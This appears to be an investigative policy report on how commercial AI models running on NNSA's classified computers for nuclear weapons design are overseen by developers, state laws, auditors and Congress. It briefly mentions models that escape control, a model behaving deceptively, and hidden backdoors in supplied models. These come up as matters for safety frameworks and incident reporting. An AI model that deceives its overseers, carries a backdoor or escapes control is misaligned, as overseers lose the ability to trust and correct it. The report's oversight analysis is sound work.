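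Anthropic's general policy also forbids designing weapons, and the exceptions it published for government agencies in 2024 left that ban in place. Lin found that an addendum later removed some of the civilian restrictions for Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. In talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic then offered to drop all its limits except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, neither of which covers warhead design. The offer did not cover DOE, but it suggests that Anthropic's objections to military work would not have kept Claude out of the weapons program.

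OpenAI's public limits on its Pentagon work leave a similar gap. A company spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". Using a model to propose a component for an engineer to approve would probably break none of these rules.

In 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to work on technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Its policy for generative AI still bars dangerous and illegal uses, but allows exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. xAI's acceptable use policy bars developing weapons of mass destruction. Any of the four companies can agree to different terms with a government customer, so their published policies don't reliably show what a weapons laboratory may do.

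### The "specially configured" model

The "specially configured" guardrails that Williams mentioned on the Aires Tide model probably had to differ from the public version's, because a warhead designer's ordinary questions are ones a public model should refuse and a nuclear classifier should flag. The public still has an interest in knowing what changed, because loosening a model's refusals could also affect how readily it admits uncertainty or objects to a bad assumption. Only tests of the altered version would show whether that happened.

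Developers usually publish such tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's April 2025 card for o3, probably the model in question, describes the public version and does not mention any version for the laboratories. OpenAI wrote in its card for a smaller model, o3-mini, that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data in its nuclear tests, and that a full assessment of proliferation risk would need DOE's help. If DOE or the laboratories have since tested the altered model on classified problems, the results do not appear to be public.

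OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, addresses the question more directly. The April 2025 version calls for a new assessment if a significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, makes the old assessment inapplicable. Delivering weights to one guarded computer is much less risky than releasing them to everyone. OpenAI may have decided that the old assessment still applied, but it has not published its reasoning.

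Anthropic has disclosed a little more about its own equivalent. When it announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models refuse less often when they encounter classified material and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. Only people working in classified environments could use them, according to The Washington Times (2025). Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, applies only to its mainline, general-access models. Outsiders therefore know that the specialized models follow somewhat different rules, but they don't know all of those rules.

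The main question about design work is how often an authorized engineer would accept a model's wrong answer about an aging part. Even a full system card might not answer it, because the companies' safety frameworks aren't designed to measure this. They mostly cover outsiders who might use a model to build a weapon, and models that escape control.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Three laws now require the largest developers to disclose something about safety, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027.

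| Law | Publication | Incident reports | Federal, classified or military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, plus a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Critical safety incidents, to a state office within 15 days | Excludes lawful federal activity from "catastrophic risk"; gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract; allows national security redactions |
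| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | A safety framework and model reports, much as in California | Safety incidents, to a state office within 72 hours | Largely follows California's approach |
| EU AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | A summary of the content used for training | Serious incidents involving the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | Does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes |

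California's law could apply to a laboratory version, because a developer that substantially modifies a frontier model must publish a new report when it supplies the modified model to a customer. The law doesn't make clear whether different guardrails count as a substantial modification. It also came too late for the o3 weights, which reached Los Alamos more than seven months before it took effect. A developer that leaves out information for national security reasons must describe and justify the omission as far as those concerns allow, so readers of a report on a later model could at least learn that something was left out.

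The public would probably learn nothing about ordinary design errors from the incident-reporting rules. California's rules mainly cover events such as deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, so a wrong density in a warhead calculation would not qualify. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, although the state will publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027. European regulators could ask OpenAI about o3 as it is sold in Europe, but almost certainly not about the copy on Venado.

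Federal purchasing rules have a similar gap. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which also binds NNSA, requires vendors of large language models to supply transparency documents and give notice of model updates. It also calls for accuracy thresholds and testing before use. Vendors give these documents to the government, but the public could at least request them under FOIA.

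The rules do not apply to AI used as part of a national security system, or to the contracts under which companies run the laboratories. They would therefore not cover a license for Venado, whether NNSA or Triad bought it. The Department of Energy encourages its officials to apply the rules to national security systems where feasible, and has promised further guidance on the operating contracts.

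### What the break with Anthropic changed

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its last two restrictions. At the time, Claude was available across Livermore, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson told a trade publication that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

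The outcome at Livermore became public through a lawsuit. Anthropic sued DOE and many other agencies on 9 March, and an executive disclosed in a sworn statement that Livermore had told the company it was shutting Claude down. Lin repeated this in the 26 March opinion that blocked the ban. *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred the agencies from enforcing the president's directive but left them free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means.

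*Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026) reports that in April the government told the court it had restored access to Anthropic's products across its systems and contracts. This suggests that Livermore's staff could use Claude again, but neither the laboratory nor the company appears to have confirmed it publicly.

In August, Lin made the ruling final and set aside the agencies' actions to carry out the ban. The Pentagon won a separate case in September, when the appeals court in Washington upheld its power under another law to label Anthropic a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The label lets the Pentagon bar Claude from Defense Department work. NNSA is part of DOE, so the decision does not by itself remove Claude from the laboratories, though they also do some work for the Pentagon.

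Nothing in the public record shows that the dispute changed the AI available for classified warhead design. The only known loss was at Livermore, which probably lost an online service. The public learned of it because Anthropic had a business reason to tell a court. If NNSA removed a model from an air-gapped machine, the developer might not know, or might not be allowed to disclose it.

Companies also have reason to fear the consequences of speaking. Before the ban, Anthropic had expected several hundred million dollars of public-sector revenue in 2026. Lin concluded that the government was probably punishing the company for publicly criticizing the Pentagon, and later ruled that the ban had violated the First Amendment. But in the Washington case, the appeals court found no First Amendment violation in the Pentagon's label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic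 PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The government's appeal of the California ruling was still pending in October. A developer that wanted to warn the public about its model's use at Los Alamos could not be sure the courts would protect it, even if the warning contained no secrets.

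## What the inspector general and the GAO have examined

As of early December 2026, neither DOE's inspector general nor the GAO had published or publicly announced an audit of commercial AI models on NNSA's classified computers. Both offices have auditors with clearances, who can read classified records at Los Alamos and interview the people who use o3 there without waiting for a company to disclose anything. The case for leaving oversight to insiders depends on someone in their position doing this.

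### What the two offices may do

The President appoints DOE's inspector general, subject to Senate confirmation. The law requires the President to choose without regard to party (Bureaucracy Times, *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes*, 2026). The President can dismiss an inspector general after giving Congress 30 days' notice and the reasons. The office is part of the department it audits, but it has a legal right to the department's records and can subpoena documents from companies. The Secretary of Energy cannot block its audits on national security grounds, even when they involve nuclear secrets, though the Secretary of Defense may block some audits by the Pentagon's inspector general on those grounds.

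GAO works for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term that the President cannot cut short. GAO has its own right to agency records and can sue an agency that withholds them. It can't sue over activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but that designation would probably not fit warhead design. Auditors from GAO and the inspector general's office still need the right clearances to see Restricted Data.

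The inspector general can open an audit without anyone's permission, and Congress sometimes orders one by law. GAO can also act on its own, but most of its work comes from laws, committee reports and requests from committee leaders. Members in the minority can also request reviews. In a letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray asked the inspector general on 20 November to examine Project Velocity, DOE's rewrite of 46 of its operating directives and cancellation of four others. They asked whether laboratory contractors had drafted any of the new language and requested a briefing on the review's scope within 30 days. The inspector general could decline the request. A member's staff could perhaps write a similar letter about AI on Venado in an afternoon.

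Neither office can order NNSA to change anything, so the pressure has to come from the congressional committees that read their reports and control the budget. At the end of March 2026, DOE had accepted but not yet carried out 233 of the inspector general's recommendations, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The oldest, from 2007, concerned beryllium contamination, and two came from a 2023 audit of unclassified cybersecurity at Los Alamos. An agency that receives GAO recommendations must tell Congress what it plans to do about them, but it may take years to act.

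When a report contains sensitive material, auditors can publish a shorter version. The DOE Office of Inspector General did this with *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026). It withheld the full audit, which the accounting firm KPMG had carried out, and released a memorandum and a page of highlights. KPMG found eight areas for improvement and made 11 recommendations, all of which the department accepted, but the released documents don't identify which offices or systems had the problems.

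That audit contained controlled unclassified information, a category less sensitive than classified material. A classified audit would also need a review by classification officials, who work for the department that the auditors may have criticized. The public version can still be useful. When Samuel Bodman was energy secretary (2005–2009), the inspector general examined foreign researchers' laptops at an NNSA laboratory and, separately, access to some of DOE's most closely held intelligence. Lobsenz could report in Defense Daily that counterintelligence staff feared visitors might download data from the laboratory's internal network, although the inspector general did not name the laboratory.

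### An office without a confirmed leader

DOE has not had a Senate-confirmed inspector general since 24 January 2025, when President Trump fired inspectors general across the government. Teri Donaldson's six years in the post ended that day, according to the *List of Department of Energy appointments by Donald Trump*. By late November 2026 the White House had sent the Senate six nominations for inspector general, none of them for DOE.

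Sarah Nelson, the office's assistant inspector general for management, has signed its major reports since at least December 2025. Kaptur and Murray addressed Nelson as acting inspector general, but Nelson signs as "Performing the Duties of the Inspector General". The Vacancies Act may explain the difference. Bureaucracy Times reported that GAO found the Education Department's acting inspector general had used the acting title unlawfully from December 2025 to April 2026, because the Act's time limit had expired on 19 November 2025. The Energy post fell vacant in the same round of firings, so the same deadline probably applied.

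The office has at least avoided the leadership turnover at the Education Department's inspector general office, which Newhouse (2026) described in *Trump's new Education IG nominee continues dizzying run of leadership changes*. Nelson also reported that DOE had not interfered with the office's independence. But a temporary leader may hesitate to open an audit of a program that the administration is promoting, and outsiders would have trouble detecting that hesitation.

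The DOE Office of Inspector General lost about 30 percent of its staff in 2025 to retirements, dismissals and the government's deferred resignation program, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). It also cut spending on travel and training, both of which an AI audit at Los Alamos would require. The office still issued 27 audit and inspection reports in the six months to March 2026, up from 18 in the previous six months. More than half of the 27 dealt with financial statements or contractors' costs.

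Those cost audits can cover a weapons laboratory, but their findings may come years later. In February 2026 the office questioned $63.6 million that Livermore's operating contractor had included in its costs for fiscal year 2021. With the same delay, an audit of Los Alamos's costs for 2025, when the laboratory installed o3, would be published in 2030.

GAO also has no permanent head. The last Comptroller General's term ended in December 2025, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026) lists a hearing on Eric Ueland's nomination for 19 November 2026.

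### The audit of AI in intelligence work

The DOE Office of Inspector General has come closest to the subject in *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024), an audit of AI at the department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence. Congress ordered the audit in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023. Auditors worked at headquarters in Washington from February to October 2024. They read laws and internal documents and interviewed federal staff, using steps supplied by the inspector general for the wider intelligence community. They did not report testing any model.

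The audit mostly measured whether the office was adopting AI as Congress had directed. Of the 13 requirements the auditors checked, two were DOE's responsibility. The office had met one by appointing a chief AI officer but had missed the other, a report to Congress on its AI work due in June 2023. The remaining 11 depended on the Director of National Intelligence, who had not yet issued most of the necessary policies. The director had given the office authority to make other transaction agreements of up to $75 million each, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, but the office had not yet used that authority.

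The auditors also found a shortage of expertise. The intelligence office's chief information officer had no experience introducing AI and planned to manage it with the controls used for ordinary computer systems. Those controls can track who changed software and when, but they won't detect that a model gives a plausible wrong answer to one question in 50. The auditors recommended training for the chief information officer and others, more attention to funding, and faster delivery of the overdue report. Management agreed to all three. Two recommendations were still open in September 2025, but the audit was no longer on the open list six months later, so the inspector general presumably considers them settled.

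One line in the audit concerns the weapons program directly. It says the intelligence office had "collaborated with" NNSA so that staff could work with Restricted Data on approved computers that host AI models. The auditors counted this as progress and did not say which models or computers were involved. They published the audit in December 2024, eight months before NNSA announced that OpenAI's models were running on the classified Venado supercomputer. The line shows that the auditors had heard about the use of Restricted Data on computers that host AI models, but not that they had examined it.

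The office said it had built all its systems in-house, so the audit involved no commercial supplier. The audit also left out AI that the national laboratories develop with money from other intelligence agencies. Even an expanded version of the audit could miss a warhead designer's use of o3, because the designer works for a weapons program, not the intelligence office.

### Warnings about governance and cybersecurity

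Each year the inspector general must identify DOE's most serious management problems. *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2025) states that the department "should establish a comprehensive governance framework" for AI, with common standards and ways to reduce risk. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported this as a finding that DOE "lacks an enterprise-wide framework" for AI and cybersecurity, which is a stronger claim than the report makes. The report's passage on cybersecurity does say that DOE lacks a central structure for overseeing risks across the department. On AI, the inspector general noted that DOE was already drafting a strategy that would cover governance.

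This survey, based largely on earlier work, mentions AI for permits, the electric grid and data centers, but not the commercial models on a classified computer, which NNSA had announced four months earlier. It suggests that DOE was still writing department-wide rules after its laboratories had begun using the models. Individual laboratories may have had good rules of their own. Livermore, for example, has a public checklist for installing a model.

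The cybersecurity audits have been broader. The inspector general's August 2025 evaluation listed 123 recommendations. ExchangeMonitor's *Inspector General says NNSA fixed some weaknesses in unclassified cyber program* (2025) reported some improvement at NNSA. The DOE Office of Inspector General's review the following year, *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026), made 73 recommendations. The office withheld parts of the review letter, including the status of every finding.

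Both reviews covered only unclassified systems, possibly because federal law lets the head of an agency choose who evaluates the security of its national security systems. The annual review could therefore check a laboratory's business network for weak passwords and leave Venado to another evaluator. Even if the reviews included Venado, they would be unlikely to catch a model's mistakes because they are security audits.

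In its May 2026 audit, KPMG found that DOE did not have a complete inventory of its information systems and needed to verify that answers to its internal data requests were complete and accurate. If headquarters asked each site to list its AI models, it might therefore get a partial list without noticing. It is unclear from the public highlights whether these problems extend to classified systems.

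### GAO's work on the weapons complex

A Senate committee requested GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a July report on scientific facilities. GAO examined an internal NNSA plan for 46 investments over 20 years, interviewed officials and contractors at all three weapons laboratories, visited Los Alamos and Sandia, and toured six facilities. It found that NNSA hadn't finished estimating the staff and equipment it would need and had no plans to update its assessment as priorities changed. NNSA has promised to address the updates by the end of 2026 and finish the estimates by the end of 2027.

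GAO cited AI as one example of a technology that could change those priorities. It also wrote that NNSA combines simulation with AI to "design, certify, sustain, and assess nuclear weapons". This describes AI's role more plainly than most of NNSA's own public statements do, and it supports the concern that the same technology could help both to design a part and to check it. GAO did not pursue the point because the committee had asked about facilities, staff and money. The audit began in October 2024, three months before Los Alamos announced its agreement with OpenAI.

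GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), published in February, is a good example of what steady auditing can make public, though it doesn't concern AI. GAO reviewed 28 NNSA construction projects estimated to cost more than $30 billion in total. Among the 16 projects with approved budgets and schedules, total cost overruns grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion by June 2025, and total delays grew from nine years to 30. Two buildings for processing uranium accounted for about 80 percent of the extra cost. GAO named both buildings and traced many of the problems to poor project management by NNSA's contractors.

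The figures are comparable because a Senate committee asked GAO to repeat the review every two years. Nobody has publicly asked for a similar series on AI. The report also shows the limits of the auditors' influence. By December 2025, NNSA had not fully addressed eight of GAO's 21 earlier recommendations on major projects.

FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration* describes a 2022 GAO review that covered NNSA's ordinary information technology, including the computers used for weapons design. NNSA had fully adopted four of six basic cybersecurity practices for that technology. Neither the agency nor its contractors had a complete continuous monitoring strategy. NNSA had no strategy for managing cyber risk to the computer systems inside weapons or in constant contact with them.

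The same review found that three of seven contractors did not accept that their contracts made them responsible for overseeing subcontractors' cybersecurity, although an NNSA directive required this oversight. If Triad bought the license for o3, OpenAI may be one of its subcontractors. A contractor that did not accept this responsibility might never ask how OpenAI protects the laboratory's version of the model.

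It is hard to tell how much NNSA has fixed since 2022. Later findings suggest that a related problem persisted across DOE, though they don't show that the same three contractors still reject the duty. In December 2025 the inspector general reported that various contractors still followed outdated cybersecurity requirements, and some officials said they had little or no money to meet the new ones. In 2026 KPMG found outdated contracts and related problems with the standard terms for contractors and subcontractors.

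### Could there be a secret audit?

A classified audit of AI at the laboratories could exist without the public knowing, but the inspector general probably did not finish one during the first months of the Venado deployment. The office reports to Congress every six months on audits it closed without telling the public, and it said it had issued no undisclosed audit or inspection reports from April 2025 through March 2026. The published lists for that year include no audit of AI.

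The office kept some smaller products private, including reviews of contractors' cost filings and notices of cybersecurity weaknesses, but it published the titles of the cost reviews and the number of notices. NNSA received six notices in the six months to March 2026, and the office said it later summarizes such notices in its unclassified cybersecurity report. These private products are therefore unlikely to include a review of o3.

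Those reports would not include an audit that was unfinished in March 2026 or began later. GAO might also have briefed a committee in secret without publishing a version of the briefing. Nobody from the inspector general's office testified before Congress during the year the two reports cover, so there is no testimony from that office to check for mention of an unpublished audit.

Defenders have good grounds for saying that cleared auditors can examine this work, since auditors have visited the laboratories, read internal plans and reviewed weapons-design computers. No public evidence supports the defenders' further claim that auditors already monitor the use of commercial AI.

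### What an audit of the models would ask

In a 2025 inspection, the inspector general found that NNSA had not set performance targets for a $90 million safety-reporting system or decided what would make it acceptable to users. For AI, auditors could start by asking what error rate NNSA had decided to accept, and for which tasks, before it put o3 on Venado. If NNSA never chose one, auditors could publish that finding without revealing anything about a warhead.

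The rest of the audit would need records from the laboratory, NNSA and the developer:

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| What did the laboratory install, and who approved it? | License and amendments, security approvals, a history of model versions |
| Who uses the model, and for what? | User accounts by program, a sample of questions and answers |
| What can the model read or change? | Access permissions, a list of connected data and simulation tools |
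| How often is it wrong? | Test problems and scores for each version, including the one with changed guardrails |
| Do people catch its mistakes? | Calculations, drawings and review notes, matched to the model's answers |
| Are later checks independent of it? | A history of the simulation code showing which parts a model wrote |
| What does the developer know? | Its tests of the laboratory's version and advice from its cleared staff |

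Matching answers to finished work would be the hardest part. For example, if o3 is logged as giving an engineer the strength of an alloy, an auditor would look up the correct value, then find the calculation in which the engineer used o3's answer and any note showing that someone had checked it. If the answer was wrong, the safeguard worked if a reviewer corrected it and failed if the error is still in the drawing. If the laboratory keeps no record connecting the answer to the calculation, nobody can tell how well its human review works.

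Auditors couldn't check every answer, so they would have to sample. If they drew 300 answers at random and found no uncaught errors, they could be about 95 percent confident that the rate of uncaught errors was below 1 percent. If staff had received 100,000 answers, nearly 1,000 uncaught errors would still be possible. It would make sense to sample more heavily from the riskiest work, such as calculations for the nuclear explosive, than from requests to tidy up a memo. For AI agents like those behind Aires Tide, auditors would need to sample whole runs, including the conditions that the agent entered into the simulation.

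Neither office is likely to have many people who can judge such answers. Either could borrow physicists from the three weapons laboratories, but staff there share Venado and may have a stake in the result. Retired designers or university scientists with clearances would be more independent. The auditors would also need access to OpenAI's own tests. The inspector general could subpoena them, but GAO's right to see a supplier's files depends partly on the contract.

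A smaller audit could start at Livermore, where staff must complete a checklist before they install a new model. An inspector could ask for the completed checklists for all models in the secure zone and compare them with the models running there. This would require little knowledge of nuclear physics and would test whether staff follow a sensible written rule.

Los Alamos could replace o3 in less time than such an audit might take. The inspector general spent about eight months on interviews and documents for the intelligence audit, and GAO spent 21 months on its report about facilities. Unless the laboratory kept the old model, its test results and its logs, auditors might be unable to reconstruct what output the designers had received from it.

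## What Congress has required

Neither office has published an audit of commercial AI, but Congress could order one. More directly, its committees can question NNSA's administrator, demand a classified briefing or withhold money until they get an answer. Defenders of the present arrangement are referring to the members of these committees when they argue that elected representatives already oversee the classified work.

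### Two sets of committees

The armed services committee in each chamber has a subcommittee on strategic forces, which drafts most of the nuclear weapons provisions in the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The NDAA sets rules for programs and authorizes spending on them, but the appropriations committees provide the money. NNSA's money is in the energy and water bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the defense spending bill does not fund nuclear weapons. The appropriators who deal with the Pentagon's AI contracts are therefore not necessarily the ones who fund o3 on Venado.

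Committees put many of their demands in the report that accompanies a bill rather than in the law itself. Agencies usually comply because the same members will write next year's bill. Some instructions go into a classified annex, and some questions come up only in closed briefings. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its 2027 bill in closed sessions, according to Exchange Monitor's *SASC advances fiscal 2027 NDAA summary with SLCM-N language*. If the public documents contain no question about AI, that is only weak evidence that nobody asked one.

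Congress can enforce these requests through conditions on funding. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to withhold certain NNSA funds until the agency starts building two production facilities and picks at least two sites for enriching uranium. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a draft stopgap funding bill from December 2026, covers special spending authority for a few NNSA construction projects. It would require the energy secretary and the White House budget director each to give the appropriators at least three days' notice before each use of that authority.

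The strategic forces subcommittee's draft of the 2027 NDAA, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, takes a blunter approach. A Pentagon official would have to certify each year that the budget fully funds the user equipment and ground control for satellite navigation. If the official couldn't, the secretaries of the military departments would lose a tenth of their travel money. Congress could do something similar with NNSA's AI budget, for instance by withholding part of it until the agency delivered error rates for the models on its classified computers.

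More generally, the Atomic Energy Act requires the Secretary of Energy to keep the committees that oversee the department "fully and currently informed" of its activities. Read literally, that already covers every use of o3 at Los Alamos. In practice, NNSA has to decide what is worth reporting, and the committees can't easily object to being left uninformed about a problem they don't know exists.

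### Who may see Restricted Data

Members of Congress don't need security clearances because agencies treat their office as sufficient, but agencies still expect them to have a need to know. NNSA would therefore normally share secret warhead information with the committees responsible for its work, not with any member who asked. House members must swear an oath not to disclose classified information before they can see any.

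Staff have to pass a background investigation. For most Restricted Data they need a Q clearance, DOE's highest. Some committee staff have it, but aides in members' personal offices seldom do.

These rules make it hard for a member to get a second opinion. Suppose NNSA tells a subcommittee that o3 gives wrong answers to 2 percent of a set of classified test questions. A member can't show the results to a university computer scientist and ask whether 2 percent is good or whether the test was too easy. If the only aide in the room with a Q clearance knows warheads but not AI, those questions might not occur to anyone there.

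Members are freer than their staff to speak about what they learn. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. But the clause doesn't cover a press interview, and each chamber can punish its members for revealing secrets, even by expelling them. Staff who reveal secrets can lose their jobs and face prosecution.

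A safer course is to hint at the problem, as Senator Ron Wyden did in 2011. He warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a law that expanded surveillance, but he couldn't explain why. The public learned the details two years later from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. A senator who was unhappy with the testing of AI at Los Alamos could give a similar warning. Voters would then know that a senator had looked at the testing and objected to it, but not whether the objection was reasonable.

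### The 2026 act

President Trump signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025, less than four months after NNSA announced that OpenAI's models were running on Venado. Section 3117 allows NNSA to spend its AI money only on its nuclear security missions, according to the text in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*). The limit covers research, programs that put AI to use, and computing hardware. The laboratories may still support national security AI programs outside DOE if the customer pays the full cost, including utilities, and the work doesn't interfere with the nuclear mission.

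Los Alamos had promoted its agreement with OpenAI partly for its benefits to medicine and energy, and Congress probably didn't want NNSA to become the government's general-purpose AI laboratory. Section 3117 puts no limit on what a model may do in warhead design, and it requires no report. To check whether NNSA was obeying it, a committee would have to ask how the agency divides its AI budget.

Section 3113 of the same act created a "rapid capabilities program" at NNSA to develop new or modified nuclear weapons in five years instead of the usual 10 to 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. A shorter schedule gives designers more reason to use AI and less time to check its output. The federation's summary doesn't mention a duty to report on AI in the program. Section 3113 is also missing from the AI provisions listed in the Congressional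 Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), but that list is selective and omits section 3117 too.

Congress demanded much more on other subjects. The act requires an annual report on the B-21 bomber that tracks costs and milestones in six-month steps, and the head of GAO must assess whether the report is good enough. The Federation of American Scientists took such provisions as a sign that Congress didn't trust the Pentagon and DOE to deliver their nuclear programs. If so, the distrust seems to have been about delays and cost overruns, because Congress asked for very little information about the software that would help NNSA work faster.

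The act's AI requirements fall mostly on the Pentagon. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions. One requires a Pentagon team to write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028. A "major" system is one that has at least 500 users a year and is not used solely for research, development or testing. Extending that rule to NNSA unchanged might achieve little, since a weapons laboratory could plausibly describe almost all its work as research and development.

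Section 6603 comes closer to covering DOE. It calls for policies on testing the publicly available AI models that intelligence agencies use in classified environments. DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence is part of the intelligence community, so the policies could apply there, but they probably wouldn't apply to a warhead designer at Los Alamos using the same model.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Pentagon is meeting even its new duties. The act required the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had done so, though the law didn't require an announcement. In a public letter in March, Senator Jim Banks had asked for a staff briefing on the committee, but any answer given there might not be made public.

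### The 2027 bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved H.R. 8800, its NDAA for fiscal year 2027, on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The full House passed it 216 to 212 on 22 July (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Most Democrats voted no because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans had also arranged to attach a contentious voting bill before sending H.R. 8800 to the Senate. The previous year's act didn't get its final vote until 17 December. The provisions described here come from the subcommittee's May 2026 draft, and any final law may differ.

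Section 3113 of that draft (unrelated to section 3113 of the 2026 act) would let NNSA use the Pentagon's authority to make other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Only the administrator or the principal deputy could use that authority. Starting on 1 March 2028, NNSA would have to send the congressional defense committees an annual report with the number of agreements, who took part, and the purpose and amount of each agreement.

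This part of the draft doesn't mention AI, but the report could be the first regular document listing for Congress which AI companies NNSA pays, for what and how much. It would omit some deals, such as a license Triad bought under its operating contract. The committees also might not learn from the report about an agreement signed in January 2027 until 14 months later, when the laboratory could already be using a newer model.

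The public might end up with less information than it has now. The draft doesn't require NNSA to publish the report. The Pentagon's version of this authority lets the department withhold some confidential business information from FOIA requesters for five years, and NNSA would probably gain the same protection. That could make it even harder for a reporter to get the terms of a future agreement with OpenAI.

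Under Section 1633 of the subcommittee's draft, the Pentagon and DOE would report to Congress on their overall nuclear weapons plans in 2027 and then every four years, instead of every two years as they do now. The reports cover the stockpile, the laboratories and plants, the missiles and aircraft that carry the weapons, and the command system. Cost estimates would cover the Pentagon's regular planning period, normally five years, instead of ten. The draft would also replace a description of plans to "enhance the safety, security, and reliability" of the stockpile with one of plans to "sustain and modernize" it.

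Less frequent reports would save officials some work, and a plan for buildings and missiles may not change much in two years, but AI changes faster. Los Alamos helped fly an AI-designed test vehicle about 16 months after announcing its agreement with OpenAI. If the next two reports came out in 2027 and 2031, the laboratories could adopt and retire a series of models between those dates.

In its instructions to agencies, the subcommittee also asks NNSA for three briefings, none of them about AI. They cover a storage project at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, NNSA's long-term needs for fusion-related high-yield experiments, and supplies of American uranium. But elsewhere in the same document, the House Armed Services Committee told the Missile Defense Agency to explain which gaps its planned AI and other digital upgrades would fill, and to describe in detail the whole project, its total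 cost and its schedule.

The subcommittee could have asked NNSA the same questions. NNSA didn't announce Aires Tide until 24 June, after the committee had approved the bill. But the installation on Venado had been public for nine months when the subcommittee wrote its draft, and Vox had described it at length in April.

The Senate's summary of its own bill shows a similar pattern. The bill would allow up to two more nuclear weapon programs, but none of the items the summary lists under DOE mentions AI. For the Pentagon, the Senate Armed Services Committee wants a senior official to lead an assessment of whether adopting AI erodes essential warfighting skills. Earl Lawrence of Los Alamos raised a similar concern about junior scientists. The summary omits much detail, so the full bill or its report could contain more on NNSA.

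### A bill on frontier AI contracts

On 2 June 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents. The bill covers contracts with "the Department", defined as the Department of Defense. It does not name the Department of Energy or the National Nuclear Security Administration, so it would not cover a license for Venado.

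The bill also lists uses of AI that would need a senior official's approval, including lethal targeting and some cyber operations but not warhead design. Before approving a use, the official would have to make sure that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, written down how it can fail, and kept logs good enough for a later investigation. The bill would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets or launching nuclear weapons.

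It could still affect the laboratories indirectly. A company with a covered Pentagon contract would have to report certain incidents involving any AI model it had developed, and the wording doesn't clearly limit the requirement to copies sold to the Pentagon. The company would have 72 hours to report stolen weights or tampering, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior such as deception. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

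Those committees also oversee NNSA. If OpenAI discovered a hidden backdoor in a model it had supplied to both the Pentagon and Los Alamos, the committees could hear about it within two weeks and ask NNSA whether the laboratory's copy had the same flaw. The bill lets the defense secretary decide whether to pass the warning directly to DOE.

An ordinary mistake in a warhead calculation would almost certainly not count as an incident, and OpenAI probably wouldn't see a mistake made on an air-gapped machine. The notices would go to the committees, with no public version. In July Basumallik and colleagues noted that both chambers' drafts of the 2027 NDAA had provisions on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon, so part of Gillibrand's idea could survive even if the bill fails.

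### What members have asked in public

Hearings are the easiest place for the public to watch members press NNSA about commercial models. Williams's written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025 mentioned AI as something the agency's future supercomputers should support. Aires Tide and the Amazon cloud both became public in June 2026. NNSA's budget hearings are usually in the spring, so the first regular hearings where members can publicly ask about either should come in 2027.

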